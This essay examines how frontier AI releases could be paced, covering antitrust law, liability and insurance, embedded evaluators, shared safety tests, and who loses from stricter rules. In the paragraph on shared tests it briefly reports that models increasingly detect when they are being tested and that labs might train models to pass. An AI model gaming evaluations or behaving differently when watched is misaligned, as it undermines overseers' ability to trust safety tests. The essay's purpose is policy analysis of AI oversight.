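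Some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Labs can share test methods, help write technical standards, and jointly ask Congress for a law. Each lab can also decide on its own to match a careful rival. But in September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from legislators calling for all frontier labs to negotiate a common pace immediately, with outsiders verifying it. Neither that letter nor the White House accord's regular meetings on safety standards exempts the labs from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not excuse oil companies that had propped up petrol prices.

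Congress could exempt a specific safety agreement between labs from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already provides a similar protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. It would be simpler for a regulator to set the waiting period before release, because the labs would then not need an agreement.

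There is little reason to let labs agree on prices as part of a deal on safety testing. Higher prices would bring in more money, but labs are shorter of time for testing than of money, and higher profit margins would give them even more reason to launch first to win customers.

### Can liability and insurance make labs pay for the harm?

Suppose that skipping three weeks of tests adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, more than the $200 million to $400 million the delay would cost Anthropic. A lab that had to pay for all the damage would therefore delay the release to finish the tests. The table shows what happens when a lab might not have to pay for all of it.

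| Situation | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| The lab pays for all the damage | $500 million |
| Courts hold it responsible in one such case out of four | $125 million |
| It is always responsible but has only $10 billion to lose | $5 million |

The middle row matters most for the leading labs. If someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims may never learn of it. Even if they do, they would have to show that the lab was careless. The last row applies to small companies, including many that host open-weight models, and liability gives these companies the least reason to be careful about the worst accidents.

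Amodei wants any new law to leave existing liability in place (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company would pay damages when it failed to take reasonable care, and obeying the safety rules would not automatically protect it. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough by itself because the incentives are misaligned. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help most with accidents like the break-ins of 2026, where investigators could trace the damage to a particular lab.

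American courts don't have to accept a lab's defense that its tests were no shorter than everyone else's. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug companies provided them. A common testing standard would still make lawsuits easier to judge, and the accord's control standards could serve as one.

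Insurance could make labs pay every year for the risk of a future accident. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge more for a model with three days of outside testing than for one with three weeks. But the worst accidents may be too large for the insurance industry to cover, as Anthropic itself has warned. The US nuclear industry partly addresses this problem by sharing the cost. If an accident costs more than a power plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other plants have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Labs in a similar pool would have a strong reason to complain when a rival cut its tests short, though $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the trillion-dollar accident described above.

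### How could testing become faster and easier to trust?

Outside evaluators usually need a near-final model, so they start work when the lab most wants to finish. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators could ease this problem. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, follow training as it happens, and check whether the lab keeps its commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Evaluators who had already studied a model for two months could probably learn more in the last three days before release than Apollo could with Astra. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

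This kind of access exposes a lab's secrets, and Anthropic can withdraw it as long as it is voluntary. Evaluators with this access may also become too friendly with the people they check. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce that risk but make the labs more nervous about leaks.

A small levy on AI labs could pay evaluators without making them depend on the lab they are testing. A rate of 0.1% of revenue would have raised about $27 million from Anthropic and OpenAI combined in the third quarter. A regulator could use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to models. Both companies could easily afford this, but the regulator would struggle to spend the money quickly because few people have the skills to test these models.

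Shared tests would save some money too. If a good set of biology tests costs $12 million to design, six labs could pay $2 million each. More importantly, outsiders could compare the results, which they can't easily do while each lab chooses its own tests. However, labs might train their models to pass, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The organisation running the tests would have to keep many of the questions secret and replace them often.

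### Who would lose from stricter rules?

Small labs have some reason to worry about required tests. If the tests cost $20 million per model, that is about 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. *Fortune* found that companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit them for the federal review, and some feared that customers would choose "government-approved" closed models instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race increases the danger but objects to letting the industry, including the company that is winning, police itself.

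An exemption for small companies, like SB 53's revenue threshold, reduces their compliance costs but leaves a gap if one of them builds a dangerous model. A better law would apply to models based on what they can do and use public money to test small companies' models. That would also weaken the argument that the leading labs support regulation because it protects them from competitors.

Customers would also lose something, because useful models would arrive later. A fixed 30-day wait need not make releases less frequent, since a lab can develop its next model while the last one is under review, but customers would always be a month behind. At the rate average prices fell on Vercel between April and October, that delay would mean paying about 15% more per token. The actual increase would be smaller, since labs can cut the price of an existing model without new tests. But the delay would matter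 more to anyone who urgently needed the new model's abilities, such as a hospital or a team defending a network.

The last objection is that buyers would move to foreign or open-weight models. This is unlikely during a delay of a few weeks, because open-weight models receive only about 4% of what American companies spend on models, despite being far cheaper. Foreign competition matters more in a slowdown of several years. Amodei opposes stopping because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and Lifland concludes that the US lead over China is too short for a long slowdown to work without an international agreement.

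People who want to misuse a model switch more readily than businesses do, and some would move to an open-weight model without safeguards. No regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a testing rule has to apply before the developer publishes the weights. Congress could also forbid American cloud companies to host untested models. That would cover Chinese models that businesses run in the US, but not a copy on a criminal's own computers.
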